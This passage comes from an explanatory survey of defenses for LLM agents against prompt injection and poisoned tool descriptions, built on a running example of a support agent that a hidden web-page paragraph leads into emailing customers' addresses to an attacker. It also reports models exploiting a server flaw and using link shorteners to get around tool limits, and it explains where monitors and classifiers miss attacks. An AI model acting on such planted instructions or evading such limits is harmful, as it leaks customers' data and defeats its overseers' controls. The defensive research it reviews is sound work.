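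Pattern rules would do better on some of the other misbehavior that Anthropic disclosed at the same time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups. In one, a model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which is the kind of attack that signatures describe. In another, models used link shorteners to get around limits in a web-fetching tool, which a rule against link shorteners would flag.

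### Classifiers, judges and rewriters

The cheapest semantic filter is a trained text classifier. Its developers collect attacks and harmless texts, label them, and train a small model to tell them apart. One common type, the support vector classifier, first turns a text into numbers, one for each word. The number is high if the word is frequent in this text and rare in others. The classifier then computes

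`score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b`

where each `x` is the number for one word, and training sets the weights `w` and the constant `b`. A positive score means an attack. Suppose "must" has a weight of 3, "get" has a weight of −2, and `b` is −1. A text with 0.6 for "must" and 0.1 for "get" scores 1.8 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.6, so the classifier flags it.

This method ignores word order. BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, processes each word in context, so it can distinguish "order" meaning a purchase from "order" meaning a command. Developers train the ready-made model further on their labeled examples. Either kind of classifier is small enough to run on the shop's own server, but neither has access to the customer's request unless the developer supplies it.

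A second design uses a large language model as a judge, which decides whether a proposed call serves the user's request. At the shop, the judge would compare a customer's question about a damaged parcel with the agent's attempt to send 500 addresses to an unfamiliar account. It needs no earlier example of that attack to detect the mismatch. *Protect agentic AI applications with Datadog AI Guard* (Bordeau, Mola and George) describes a commercial judge that checks each call's arguments and output against the agent's goal and, where relevant, earlier steps in the conversation. It labels what it flags with tags such as `data-exfiltration`. Customers can start in monitor-only mode and turn on blocking once they have reviewed the false alarms.

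Classifiers and judges allow or refuse a call, and a refusal can leave the customer without an answer. A language model can instead rewrite the traffic. It could delete the hidden paragraph from the attacker's web page and pass on the rest, so the agent would still see the photographs of the parcel and continue working on the ticket.

### Classifiers for tool descriptions

Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, trained classifiers to recognize poisoned tool descriptions. They took 485 malicious descriptions from MCPTox, the attack collection also used to test ClawGuard. They gathered harmless descriptions from public code by developers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Atlassian, and read each one to check it. They set aside about a tenth of the combined 1,440 descriptions for the final test.

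The rest were too few for training, so the researchers translated each description into Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean and back into English, and kept the paraphrases that differed enough from the original. This brought the training set to nearly 4,000.

For comparison, they ran the pattern rules from Cisco's MCP Scanner, written in the YARA format, without changing them. The test set had 48 malicious and 94 harmless descriptions:

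| Detector | Attacks caught, of 48 | False alarms, of 94 |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's YARA rules | 10 | 6 |
| BERT without training on the task | 2 | 16 |
| BERT after training | 48 | 0 |
| Support vector classifier | 48 | 0 |
| BiLSTM, an older type of neural network | 48 | 0 |

Mattsson and colleagues summarize these results with the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). The YARA rules had 62.5% precision and 20.8% recall, for an F1 score of 31.25%, while the three trained models each had an F1 score of 100%.

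The comparison gave the classifiers an advantage. They had trained on hundreds of descriptions from MCPTox, the source of every attack in the test, whereas nobody had adjusted Cisco's rules to that collection. All the harmless descriptions came from elsewhere, so a classifier could have scored well by learning to tell the two sources apart. Mattsson and colleagues concede that their models would struggle with attacks that differ much from those in MCPTox, and that the perfect scores may mean the test was easy. The test also included only 94 harmless descriptions, so even with no errors on them, the true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

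An analysis of BERT's verdicts found that words such as "must", "should" and "will" pushed it toward calling a description malicious, while "get", "about" and "details" pushed it the other way. Surprisingly, "delete" and "execute" were not among the most influential words. This pattern makes sense for tool poisoning, because an honest description mostly explains what a tool does, while a poisoned one gives the model instructions. However, BERT could also flag an honest supplier's description for saying that the date "must" be in a certain format, and an attacker could choose milder words to avoid detection.

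The researchers packaged one of their best models as a check that runs just before each tool call and examines the tool the agent has selected. In the MCPTox attacks, however, one tool's poisoned description makes the agent misuse a different tool. The currency converter's description does the same, leading the agent to select `send_email`, whose own description is clean. To catch the converter, the shop would have to run the classifier on every tool description before the agent reads any of them.

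### A guard model that hardly helped

A general-purpose safety model did much worse against poisoned tool descriptions. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 32 tests for *When the Manual Lies* in which a tool's description tells the agent to do something harmful alongside the user's harmless request. The agents worked in an isolated environment with real files and network connections. An attack counted as successful only if it left evidence there, such as a new file or a server log entry.

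Without a filter, the attacks succeeded in 72.3% to 99.7% of runs, depending on the model. The agents usually completed the user's request as well, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Liu and colleagues then put filters based on Llama Guard, a family of Meta models that label text as safe or unsafe, in front of two of the models. Attack success fell from 99.7% to 84.4% for GPT-4o, but rose from 98.0% to 99.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

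Each model had 160 runs in the main test, so Gemini's rise of 1.8 points is about three runs, which is too few to support much of an explanation. The researchers suggest that the guard's instructions interfered with Gemini's own tendency to refuse, but it is safer to conclude that the guard did not help Gemini.

The small effect on GPT-4o is easier to explain, because Llama Guard looks for harmful content and a poisoned description presents the harmful step as a technical requirement. One example in the paper states that a tool has to read `/etc/passwd` to configure itself. A model trained to spot hate speech or instructions for weapons may not flag that. The Core Rule Set would match the file name, so the old pattern rule might work better than the language model on this example.

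All eight models in the benchmark came out in 2024 or the first half of 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, the Gemini preview, DeepSeek V3 and R1, QwQ 32B and Qwen3 32B. Newer agents may be more or less vulnerable to these descriptions. The study also did not test a guard trained on poisoned tools. Mattsson and colleagues' results suggest that such training would make a large difference, at least against attacks similar to those in the training data.

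### The Minimizer and the Sanitizer

The most detailed study of filters that rewrite traffic is Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. They placed a language model on each side of the tool. Each tool call goes through these steps:

1. The agent writes a call.
2. The Minimizer reads the user's task, the tool's description and the arguments. It returns the arguments without any private information that the tool does not need.
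3. The tool runs with the reduced arguments.
4. The Sanitizer reads the user's task and the tool's result. It deletes any instruction that wants the agent to do something unrelated to the task, and returns the rest in the same format.
5. The agent reads the cleaned result and decides what to do next.

At the shop, the Sanitizer could remove the hidden paragraph when `read_page` returned it, because a request for customer addresses is unrelated to a ticket about a damaged parcel. If the Sanitizer missed it, the Minimizer could still remove the 500 addresses from the email before it reached the attacker.

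Both filters use a short general prompt, which the researchers did not adapt to each model or set of tests. The filters need no training and no change to the agent. The researchers assume that the user is honest and that the tools are secure, though the data the tools return may not be.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues used four existing benchmarks. AgentDojo has 949 security tests in banking, Slack, travel and office work. Agent Security Bench has 400 tests in which the agent splits each task into two parts and picks tools for them. InjecAgent plants instructions in fixed tool results. τ-bench consists of long customer-service conversations, to which the researchers added attacks that steal data.

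The table gives the main results with GPT-4o, in percent. The trained classifier is a variant of BERT that another group trained to detect prompt injection.

| Benchmark | Filter | Tasks solved, no attack | Tasks solved, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 83.0 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| AgentDojo | Minimizer | 70.0 | 50.0 | 18.2 |
| AgentDojo | Sanitizer | 74.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
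| AgentDojo | Both | 58.4 | 58.6 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo | Trained classifier | 41.5 | 21.1 | 8.0 |
| Agent Security Bench | None | 72.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Agent Security Bench | Sanitizer | 64.3 | 63.4 | 16.3 |
| InjecAgent | None | Not measured | Not measured | 8.3 |
| InjecAgent | Sanitizer | Not measured | Not measured | 0.3 |
| τ-bench | None | 51.7 | 47.4 | 56.1 |
| τ-bench | Sanitizer | 59.1 | 63.9 | 0.0 |
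| τ-bench | Trained classifier | 6.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the Sanitizer. Adding the Minimizer could not reduce the attacks on AgentDojo any further, and it lowered the agent's task success by about 16 points when there were no attacks, because it also removed information that the tools needed. For example, a support agent often has to put a customer's own address into an email, and a cautious Minimizer might remove it.

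The trained classifier stopped most attacks too, but it made the agent close to useless on τ-bench. The text being checked probably explains much of the gap between this result and Mattsson and colleagues' perfect scores. Tool descriptions rarely give orders, but emails and web pages contain many, such as "reply by Friday" or "return the form". Unlike the Sanitizer, the classifier does not know the user's task, so it cannot tell whether such an order belongs there.

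The paper claims perfect security on all four benchmarks, but its own figures for Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent do not support this. The researchers attribute the remaining 16.3% to attack tools that do harmless things. The Sanitizer leaves text about these tools alone, and the benchmark counts any use of them as a successful attack.

It is also unclear how much the Sanitizer lowers an agent's success rate when nobody is attacking it. In the main results, the rate on AgentDojo falls from 83.0% to 74.1%, but the appendix's figures for the four kinds of task average 67.7%. On a corrected version of the benchmark, success without attacks fell from 82.0% to 67.1%. Since most of the shop's tickets are harmless, that drop of about 15 points would matter more to it than any other figure in the study.

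The researchers examined nine AgentDojo tasks where performance dropped in at least two of three runs. They attributed two of the drops to the Sanitizer deleting something necessary and seven to mistakes by the agent. The Sanitizer may still have contributed to those mistakes, because rewriting a result can make an agent more likely to misread it. The researchers also reported 100% precision for the Sanitizer, which is hard to reconcile with the two deletions.

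The security results held up with other models. With Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen3, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded against the Sanitizer on the corrected AgentDojo.

### What the benchmarks got wrong

Bhagwatkar and colleagues regard their low attack rates partly as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy. They found several faults in them.

In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted instruction replaces information that the agent needs. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attack overwrites the amounts on it. The agent then fails even if it ignores the attacker. In another task, the agent must send one person a summary of an article, and it fails if that person receives more than one new message, even if the summary is right. After researchers corrected such faults, GPT-4o without any filter solved 72.2% of the tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

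Agent Security Bench had a more serious problem. It added the attacker's tool to the agent's selection even if the agent had not chosen it, then counted any use of that tool as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose from the full list, attack success without any filter fell from 73.6% to 9.25%, so most of the apparent danger came from the test's design. The tools also return fixed answers whatever arguments they receive, so a model could get a perfect score for usefulness by calling every tool at every step.

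InjecAgent does not measure whether the agent completes the user's task, so a filter that deleted every tool result would do very well on it. Some of its attacks are also hard to identify as attacks. In one test, the user asks for the latest email about a project, and the planted text asks for an emergency vehicle to have priority at certain junctions. Without more context, even a person could not be sure that this request was out of place.

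The researchers advise against using InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench in future work, so the corrected AgentDojo and τ-bench are the better evidence for their filter. They also criticize the attacks, most of which rely on fixed phrases and conspicuous formatting. A series of harder attacks, some tailored to the Sanitizer, succeeded in 30% of the Slack tests.

### The costs of reading

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared rules with a language-model judge, DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, on the same tool calls. The figures in the table come from 300 scenarios. A false alarm is a harmless action that the filter did not simply allow, and a miss is an action it should have blocked but allowed or only warned about.

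| Filter | False alarms | Misses | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust's 170 rules | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.72 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1,345 ms |
| Rules, then the judge | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 inside NeMo Guardrails | 96.2% | 0.0% | 3,558 ms |

The judge took almost 800 times as long as the rules. For a support ticket with three tool calls, the judge adds about four seconds. A pair of filters like the Minimizer and the Sanitizer would need six model calls for the same ticket, and the Sanitizer has to write out every web page again.

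The judge missed fewer dangerous actions than the rules but raised more false alarms. It flagged routine jobs such as copying files to a test server, which look risky to a model that doesn't know the company's practices. Each scenario was a single action without a user's request, so the judge could not use its main advantage, which is comparing the action with the request. Yang also wrote both the rules and the scenarios, which further favors the rules.

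NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit designed mainly for chatbots, flagged nearly every harmless action when it used the same DeepSeek model. The wording of the prompt and the surrounding software can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, so a company that buys an LLM judge has to test the whole product on its own traffic.

The price per call depends on how much the judge reads. In Yang's simulation of 50-step sessions, a judge that reread everything at each step used about 750,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per session. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, that is 75 cents a session, or 1.5 cents a call. When little has changed, Yang's system sends only the new text and a summary of the previous verdict. This reduced usage to about 96,000 tokens per session, or 0.2 cents a call. However, a mistake in an early verdict can influence later ones.

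Filters that rewrite text have a different cost because they write tokens as well as read them, and providers usually charge more for writing. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests, the Sanitizer raised the number of tokens that the models wrote to 2.67 times that of an unprotected agent. The researchers also warn that extra calls to an outside model could leak private data. In the shop's case, those calls would send customers' details to another company.

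A judge can also give different verdicts on the same call. Yang set DeepSeek's temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next word, but notes that the provider still does not guarantee identical answers. An engineer who investigates a false alarm may therefore be unable to reproduce it. Retrying also helps an attacker. If a judge passes a certain harmful call one time in ten, and its verdicts are independent, an agent that tries five times has a 41% chance of getting through at least once.

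Finally, the attacker's text can mislead the filter as well as the agent. The Minimizer reads the tool's description, so a poisoned description could lead it to treat a second recipient as essential. Neither the Minimizer nor the Sanitizer has tools of its own, which limits the damage. A misled Sanitizer cannot send an email, but it can leave the hidden paragraph in place or change the courier's delivery date.

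A developer can reduce this risk by showing the judge only the user's request and the proposed call, so that it sees little of the attacker's text. But that judge could not have caught the invented claim in the Philadelphia tip, because it would have had to read the police page to learn that there was no description to match.

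## The case for watching the whole session

Each call in the theft from the shop looks normal on its own, because the support agent reads web pages, looks up customers and sends emails all day. Only the combination of a stranger's page, 500 addresses and an unfamiliar recipient reveals the theft, and a filter that checks calls one at a time misses most of this evidence. A defender could instead borrow from intrusion detection, recording everything the agent does in a session and judging it together.

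The idea goes back to Denning (1987), whose model detects break-ins by searching a system's audit records for abnormal patterns of use. It keeps a profile of how each subject, such as a user, normally uses each object, such as a file, and reports activity that doesn't fit the profile.

In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues applied the idea to running programs. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their method as describing a program's normal behavior by the short sequences of system calls it makes. System calls are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

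The same method would work on tool calls. Suppose the shop lists every pair of consecutive calls in last month's harmless tickets and finds only these:

- `query_orders`, then `read_page`
- `read_page`, then `send_email`
- `query_orders`, then `send_email`

The theft begins with `read_page`, then `query_orders`. That pair is not on the list, so a monitor could raise an alert before any email is sent. It would also raise an alert if a customer's linked page mentioned a second order and the agent looked it up. If last month's tickets had included such a case, the pair would be on the list and the theft would not trigger an alert.

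*ChainWatch* (Narayan, 2026) proposes a less brittle design. It divides an attack into six stages and uses a hidden Markov model to estimate, from the visible tool calls, which stage a session has probably reached. One odd call changes the estimate a little, and several in a suspicious order change it a lot. Narayan traced the design through five attacks from the research literature, which shows how the detector should respond but doesn't measure its recall or false positive rate.

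### Sessions as graphs

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) reports the fullest measurements. Zavrak trained classifiers to separate attacked sessions from harmless ones. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, covers 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker changed the arguments of tool calls, the tools' outputs, or both.

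The detector works like this:

1. It turns the session into a graph with one node for each tool call.
2. It links consecutive calls. It also links two calls if text from the first one's result reappears in the second one's arguments.
3. A small language model converts each call's arguments and result into two lists of 384 numbers, called sentence embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
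4. A graph neural network mixes each call's numbers with those of the calls linked to it.
5. The detector takes the average and the maximum of each number across the session, and a final classifier turns these into a score.

The second step skips results longer than 1,000 characters, to avoid accidental matches. The shop's list of 500 addresses runs to about 12,500 characters, so the detector would not match the text of the email to the database result. It would still link the two calls because one follows the other. The embedding covers only the first 512 characters of a text, or about 20 of the addresses. If the attacker's hidden paragraph came after the first 512 characters of the web page, the embedding would not include it.

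Zavrak first tested a detector that read no content, only metadata: the tool's name, the length of its response and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments. Its AUROC was 0.640, not far above guessing. With sentence embeddings, the same kind of network, GraphSAGE, reached 0.917. Zavrak's tables are inconsistent about whether the 0.640 came from GraphSAGE or GAT, but GAT reached 0.891 with content, so the gap is large either way.

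The network's design mattered much less than the content. These are the results for detectors that read it:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Random forest (tree ensemble) | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| GraphSAGE (graph network) | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Neural network without the graph | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |

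A tree ensemble combines the predictions of many small decision trees. Here the ensemble received only the averages and maximums from the last step, with no information about the order of the calls or the links between them, but it still beat every graph network.

This counts against the idea that the order of calls reveals an attack, but the attacks in RAS-Eval mostly change what the calls contain and seldom change which tools the agent uses. The dataset is therefore a poor test of whether session monitoring can catch a theft made up of ordinary calls in an unusual combination, which is the case such monitoring is supposed to handle best.

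Recall also depended on what the attacker had changed. In one run, GraphSAGE caught 86.9% of the attacks that altered both arguments and results, 81.8% of those that altered only results, and 36.8% (21 of 57 sessions) of those that altered only arguments. With so few sessions, the true figure for argument-only attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 50%. According to Zavrak, recall was lower for these attacks because swapping one file path or identifier hardly changes the embedding. The poisoned currency converter makes a similarly small change when it gets the agent to add one recipient to an otherwise normal email.

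The detectors did worse on a second dataset, ATBench, which has 999 usable sessions and more than 2,000 tools. The best AUROC was 0.784, from a random forest that caught 61.3% of attacks and flagged 21.1% of harmless sessions. Zavrak attributes the weaker results partly to short sessions, which typically have two or three tool calls. The support agent's tickets are just as short, so the shop's results may be closer to these than to those from the first dataset.

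The main dataset may also have a flaw, because all the attacked sessions come from one model, GLM-4-Flash, whereas the harmless ones come from eight. A classifier could score well partly by recognizing that model's writing style, much as Mattsson and colleagues' classifiers could have learned to tell two sources of tool descriptions apart. Zavrak found that metadata did not identify the model, but could not rule out that the content did.

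Finally, the detector needs the complete session, so it can help with an audit or an investigation but cannot stop an email from being sent. *AegisMCP* (2025) describes a faster design, a graph detector for home and office devices that examines traffic in 10-second batches, though its test used synthetic traffic.

### How shared tasks inflate a score

Zavrak's most useful finding for readers of such studies is about how researchers split their data. They usually shuffle all the sessions and set some aside for testing. But RAS-Eval has many sessions for each task, so a random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and the test data.

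Different tasks use different tools, so a classifier can learn to recognize the task instead of the attack. Suppose most of the shop's training examples of address changes were attacks, while most questions about deliveries were harmless. A classifier could learn to flag address changes. It would do well on a test with more sessions of the same two kinds, but would be of no use when the shop added a task for returns.

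To measure the effect, Zavrak trained the same network on both kinds of division:

| Information | Tasks shared | Tasks kept apart | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 25.8 points |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 10.1 points |

A detector that reads no content looks good enough to buy when the training and test data share tasks, but it is barely better than guessing when they don't. Scores fall less for detectors that read content, presumably because the text of attacks is somewhat similar across tasks. The scores in the earlier table all come from separate tasks, but a test on a fifth of the 80 tasks covers only 16, so even these scores rest on a narrow test.

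Companies usually have plenty of harmless sessions and few labeled attacks. Zavrak therefore tried training a network on harmless sessions first and adding labeled examples afterwards. With all the labels, this network scored 0.939, against 0.944 for one trained from scratch. With a tenth of the labels, it scored 0.686 against 0.800, so the extra step lowered the score. This suggests that a record of normal sessions may not be enough, although it doesn't test Denning's approach directly, because both networks still learned from labeled attacks.

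### Agentic Detection and Response at Uber

The best evidence from daily use comes from *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, MLSys 2026). *ADR* describes Agentic AI Detection and Response, a system that monitors the coding agents Uber's employees use. By the time of the paper, the system had run for over ten months and reached more than 7,200 computers, and it was processing over 10,000 sessions a day.

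A small program on each computer, called the sensor, reads the files where agents such as Cursor and Claude Code store their history. It rebuilds each session from the user's request, the agent's written reasoning, the tool calls and their results. It also records which MCP servers and software packages the computer has. The sensor runs once an hour, and each run takes about 0.18 seconds.

Li and colleagues preferred watching the whole session to using a gateway, mainly because a gateway has no information about why the agent made a call. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a ticket, but the agent reads the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and then sends a web request. The mismatch is obvious when the calls are viewed alongside the user's request.

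GPT-4o then screens every session and passes any that are not clearly harmless to Claude Sonnet 4 for investigation. Claude can look up a tool's source code, a list of known attack techniques and the company's security policies. Before deployment, a separate group of agents generated variants of known attacks, tested them in isolated environments, and added the most successful to the list of attack techniques.

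The researchers built a benchmark of 302 tasks from Uber's experience and from published attacks. The tasks average 28.5 tool calls, far more than a support ticket needs. They ran three published detectors on it for comparison:

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 42 | False alarms, of 260 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's system | 28 | 0 |
| ALRPHFS, which compares behavior with learned attack patterns | 17 | 34 |
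| GuardAgent, which checks behavior against policies | 9 | 30 |
| LlamaFirewall, Meta's filter for agents | 8 | 40 |

On AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, Uber's system caught all 38 attacks and raised 3 false alarms on 55 harmless tasks.

Uber's system raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks in the company's own benchmark. That is impressive, but the sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of about 1%, which would mean 100 false alarms a day at 10,000 sessions a day. The team also designed the benchmark around its own list of attack techniques, which gave its system an advantage over the others. Even so, the system missed a third of the attacks. It did worst on abuse of permissions, where it caught one attack in five, and the support agent's theft is arguably an attack of that kind.

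The first model caused some of the misses. When the researchers removed it and sent every session to the second, recall rose from 66.7% to 80.5%, but this produced two false alarms and cost 29% more. Recall fell to 57.1% without access to source code, while the policies made almost no difference.

The full system cost 2.4 cents per task and took 18.5 seconds on average. At that price, 10,000 sessions a day would cost $240. The delay hardly matters, because the sensor may not collect a session until an hour after it happened.

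In daily use, however, analysts judged 49% of the alerts that reached them to be false, many of them from long sessions in which an agent had read a large codebase. Another 17% came from Uber's own security testers. The remaining 34% were real problems, most often passwords or keys that an agent's session had exposed.

The session monitor found hundreds of such credentials, but by then many had already left the company's network. To stop these leaks, Uber added a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the agent's model, using regular expressions and a measure of how random a string looks. Of the 212 strings it flagged as credentials, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. Li and colleagues do not report how many credentials it missed.

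### Google's three layers

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a commercial service on similar lines. It reads the logs of agents that run on Google's platform, and it has three layers:

1. Fast statistical models and small machine-learning models pick out unusual sessions.
2. A slower analysis examines those sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language.
3. A detailed check goes through the individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

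The service works alongside the live agent, so it adds no delay, and it sends its findings to Google's security dashboard. Besides tool misuse and abuse of privileges, it looks for endless loops, repeated retries and runaway use of computing power. A filter that reads one call at a time would struggle with these, because each call can be fine on its own, even if the support agent is stuck and runs the same query 5,000 times.

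Uber has a language model read every session, whereas Google uses cheaper models for the first layer. That saves money, but any session the first layer does not flag never reaches the second. Google Cloud does not specify what information the first layer uses. If it resembles Zavrak's metadata, an attack that only changes the contents of calls could easily go undetected.

Google's customers have to request access and enable the service for each agent. They must also log the full text of prompts and responses, so the shop would have to keep its customers' messages in another place. Google gives no detection or false alarm rates.

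### Network traffic beneath the tool call

Every detector so far depends on the messages between the agent and the tool, and a malicious tool can do harm that never appears in them. Suppose the currency converter's description is accurate and its answers are correct, but its code also scans the shop's network each time it runs. The session record would show the price in euros but not the scan.

*ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for such tools by monitoring the network traffic they cause. A proxy on the same machine decrypts web traffic, and a second program captures the raw packets. ShieldNet combines the two into a chronological list of events, such as looking up a domain name, sending a web request or contacting another machine. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which the researchers trained on about 6,000 examples, then labels the list as harmless or as a particular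 type of attack.

For the test, a coding agent inserted malicious code into real MCP tools without changing their descriptions, inputs or outputs. The code used 29 techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. In one case, a user asked for the time in Kolkata, and the tool returned the correct time while copying the configuration of a device on the internal network. GPT-4.1 classified this session as harmless, but ShieldNet detected the attack.

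ShieldNet had an F1 score of 99.5% and a false positive rate of 0.8%. GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 2.3% when it read only the tools' inputs and outputs, which works out to catching about one attack in a hundred.

The F1 scores make the detectors look better than they are, however. One of the other detectors flagged every trace and still scored 97.4%, which is possible only if about 95% of the test traces were attacks. The false positive rate is therefore more informative, and it depended heavily on decryption. Without decryption, ShieldNet's F1 score was still 97.7%, but it flagged 89.6% of the harmless tools because it misclassified ordinary encrypted traffic as stolen data.

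A larger doubt is that ShieldNet may have learned to recognize a harmless action added to every malicious script instead of the attack itself. Yuan and colleagues added this marker, such as a ping to another machine, to confirm that each attack had run, and they kept only the traces in which it appeared. They do not mention removing it before training or testing, and the trace they print for the Kolkata case contains a ping. ShieldNet also did well on three techniques missing from its training data, but those scripts had markers too. A test without markers would settle the question.

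Unlike Zavrak's detector, ShieldNet can work while a tool is running. In a live demonstration, it checked the latest 100 events each time 50 new packets arrived. Monitoring made the agent's interactions about 21% longer. ShieldNet cannot detect harm that stays on one machine, such as deleting files or changing permissions.

### System calls and the stock tools

System calls, which Forrest and colleagues used in 1996, can reveal that local harm. King and colleagues recorded them for 4,047 agent sessions, each in its own container (a sealed-off environment for running software). A session produced about 3,500 events on average. The researchers also kept the tool descriptions and the full conversation, so they could compare detectors that had the system calls, the conversation, or both.

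Neither source was better for every attack. The table shows the average AUROC of ten detectors on four of the twelve types of attack:

| Attack | Conversation and tool descriptions | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly writes stolen data to a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| A tool or agent reads stored credentials | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| A retrieved document contains a planted reference | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
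| An attacker steers the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The secret log never appears in the conversation, so only the system calls reveal it. The planted reference changes the text the agent reads, but the computer opens and sends files much as usual. The theft from the shop is closer to the planted reference, because a database server makes similar system calls whether it returns addresses to an honest employee or a misled agent.

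Those figures come from detectors trained on every type of attack. In a harder test, the researchers left one family of attacks out of training at a time and tested on that family. XGBoost scored 0.750 with system calls alone and 0.850 with both sources. The best result was 0.922, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fine-tuned on summaries of the system calls.

The Llama model relied heavily on particular network addresses and file paths. When the researchers hid these in both training and testing, its score fell to 0.759. The attacks in the study sent data to addresses reserved for documentation, which no real website uses, so the model may have learned to recognize those addresses. But a real monitor could fairly use some of the hidden information, so 0.759 may be too low an estimate.

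King and colleagues also tried the default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source engine that raises alerts on suspicious system calls. Every session, including the harmless ones, triggered at least one rule. Counting the rules each session triggered hardly helped to tell harmless sessions from the others, with an AUROC of about 0.57.

The rules are designed for a server that does the same few things all day, where starting a shell or opening a password file is suspicious. The agent in the study, Claude Code, starts a shell to run its tools, writes hidden temporary files, and routinely opens `/etc/passwd` when loading software. A rule about sensitive files fired in 100% of both malicious and harmless sessions. A few rules were more useful, and a security team could build on these and switch off the rest. For example, connections to unusual ports occurred in 13.4% of malicious sessions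 and 4.6% of harmless ones.

The other stock tool was Cisco's MCP scanner, which checks tool descriptions before the agent starts. Mattsson and colleagues had also tested its pattern rules. On the sessions with tampered MCP servers, the scanner caught 15.9% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 16.3%, which is no better than flagging sessions at random.

The misses had two main causes. Some descriptions expressed a familiar attack in words that the rules did not cover, and 52 of the 82 malicious versions of the servers changed only the code, so their descriptions matched the originals exactly. Better rules could help with the first problem but not the second. About half of the full collection had no MCP server to scan, because the attack came through a file, a web page, the agent's memory or the user's own prompt.

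The 16.3% figure probably makes the scanner look worse than it is. The researchers counted a session as an attack only if the malicious action took place. If the scanner flagged a poisoned description and the agent then never used the tool, the alert counted as a false positive, even though a security team would have wanted it.

On the same sessions, XGBoost caught 92.2% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 3.8%, using both system calls and the conversation. It had the advantage of training on similar attacks, and it classified each session after the session had ended, whereas the scanner produced its result before the agent acted.

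A trained detector may also need retraining when a company changes its agent. King and colleagues took detectors trained on Claude Code and tested them on a different agent that used a Mistral model. XGBoost still scored 0.842, but another detector, TabPFN, fell to 0.662. TabPFN relied on the number of temporary files, which Claude Code always creates and the other agent often doesn't.

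## The case for limiting what calls can do

Every detector so far has to recognize an attack, so it fails when the attack is unlike those its makers expected. The shop could instead decide what its agent needs to do and refuse everything else. The support agent has no reason to email anyone but the customer on the ticket. A gateway (a proxy between the agent and its tools) can therefore block email to anyone else, whether the address came from a hidden paragraph, a poisoned description or the model's mistake.

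*NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, traces the idea to principles older than the field: check every access, keep the mechanism small enough to verify, and give each component only the privileges it needs. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines one such check, which it calls a gate:

`g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject`

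A gate is ordinary code that doesn't call a language model or change any data. When it rejects a tool call, the agent receives the reason instead of the tool's result and can try something else.

Writing the same limits into the agent's instructions is much less effective. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models that were given an explicit list of permitted tools and told not to use any others. The best prompt still left up to 37% of adversarial attempts unblocked. A proxy that hid the forbidden tools from the model, and checked again at each call, reduced unauthorized calls to zero. This is expected, because the proxy refuses any tool that isn't on the list, but someone still has to decide which tools to list, and that is the difficult part.

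### A lookup in place of a query

The loosest limit is the tool's own schema. Gerstenhaber and Johnson note that the server can check the arguments against the schema just before the tool runs, which is the last chance to refuse the call. A strict gateway also removes any field the schema does not declare. Suppose the poisoned currency converter gets the model to add a `bcc` field to `send_email`, which declares only `to` and `body`. The gateway drops the field, and the email goes only to the customer. If the model puts both addresses in `to`, the schema helps only if it limits that field to one address.

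A schema does little for `query_orders(sql)`, which accepts any query. The shop would do better to change the tool so that it accepts only an order number:

```json
{
  "name": "query_orders",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{5}$" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

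The shop's developer, not the model, now writes the query:

```sql
SELECT status, shipped_on FROM orders
WHERE order_id = $1 AND customer_id = $2
```

This is a parameterized query. The database receives the values separately from the SQL, so nothing in a value can become part of a command. `$1` is the order number from the call, and `$2` is the customer number, which the server takes from the ticket. Without the condition on the customer number, a misled agent could fetch other people's orders one number at a time.

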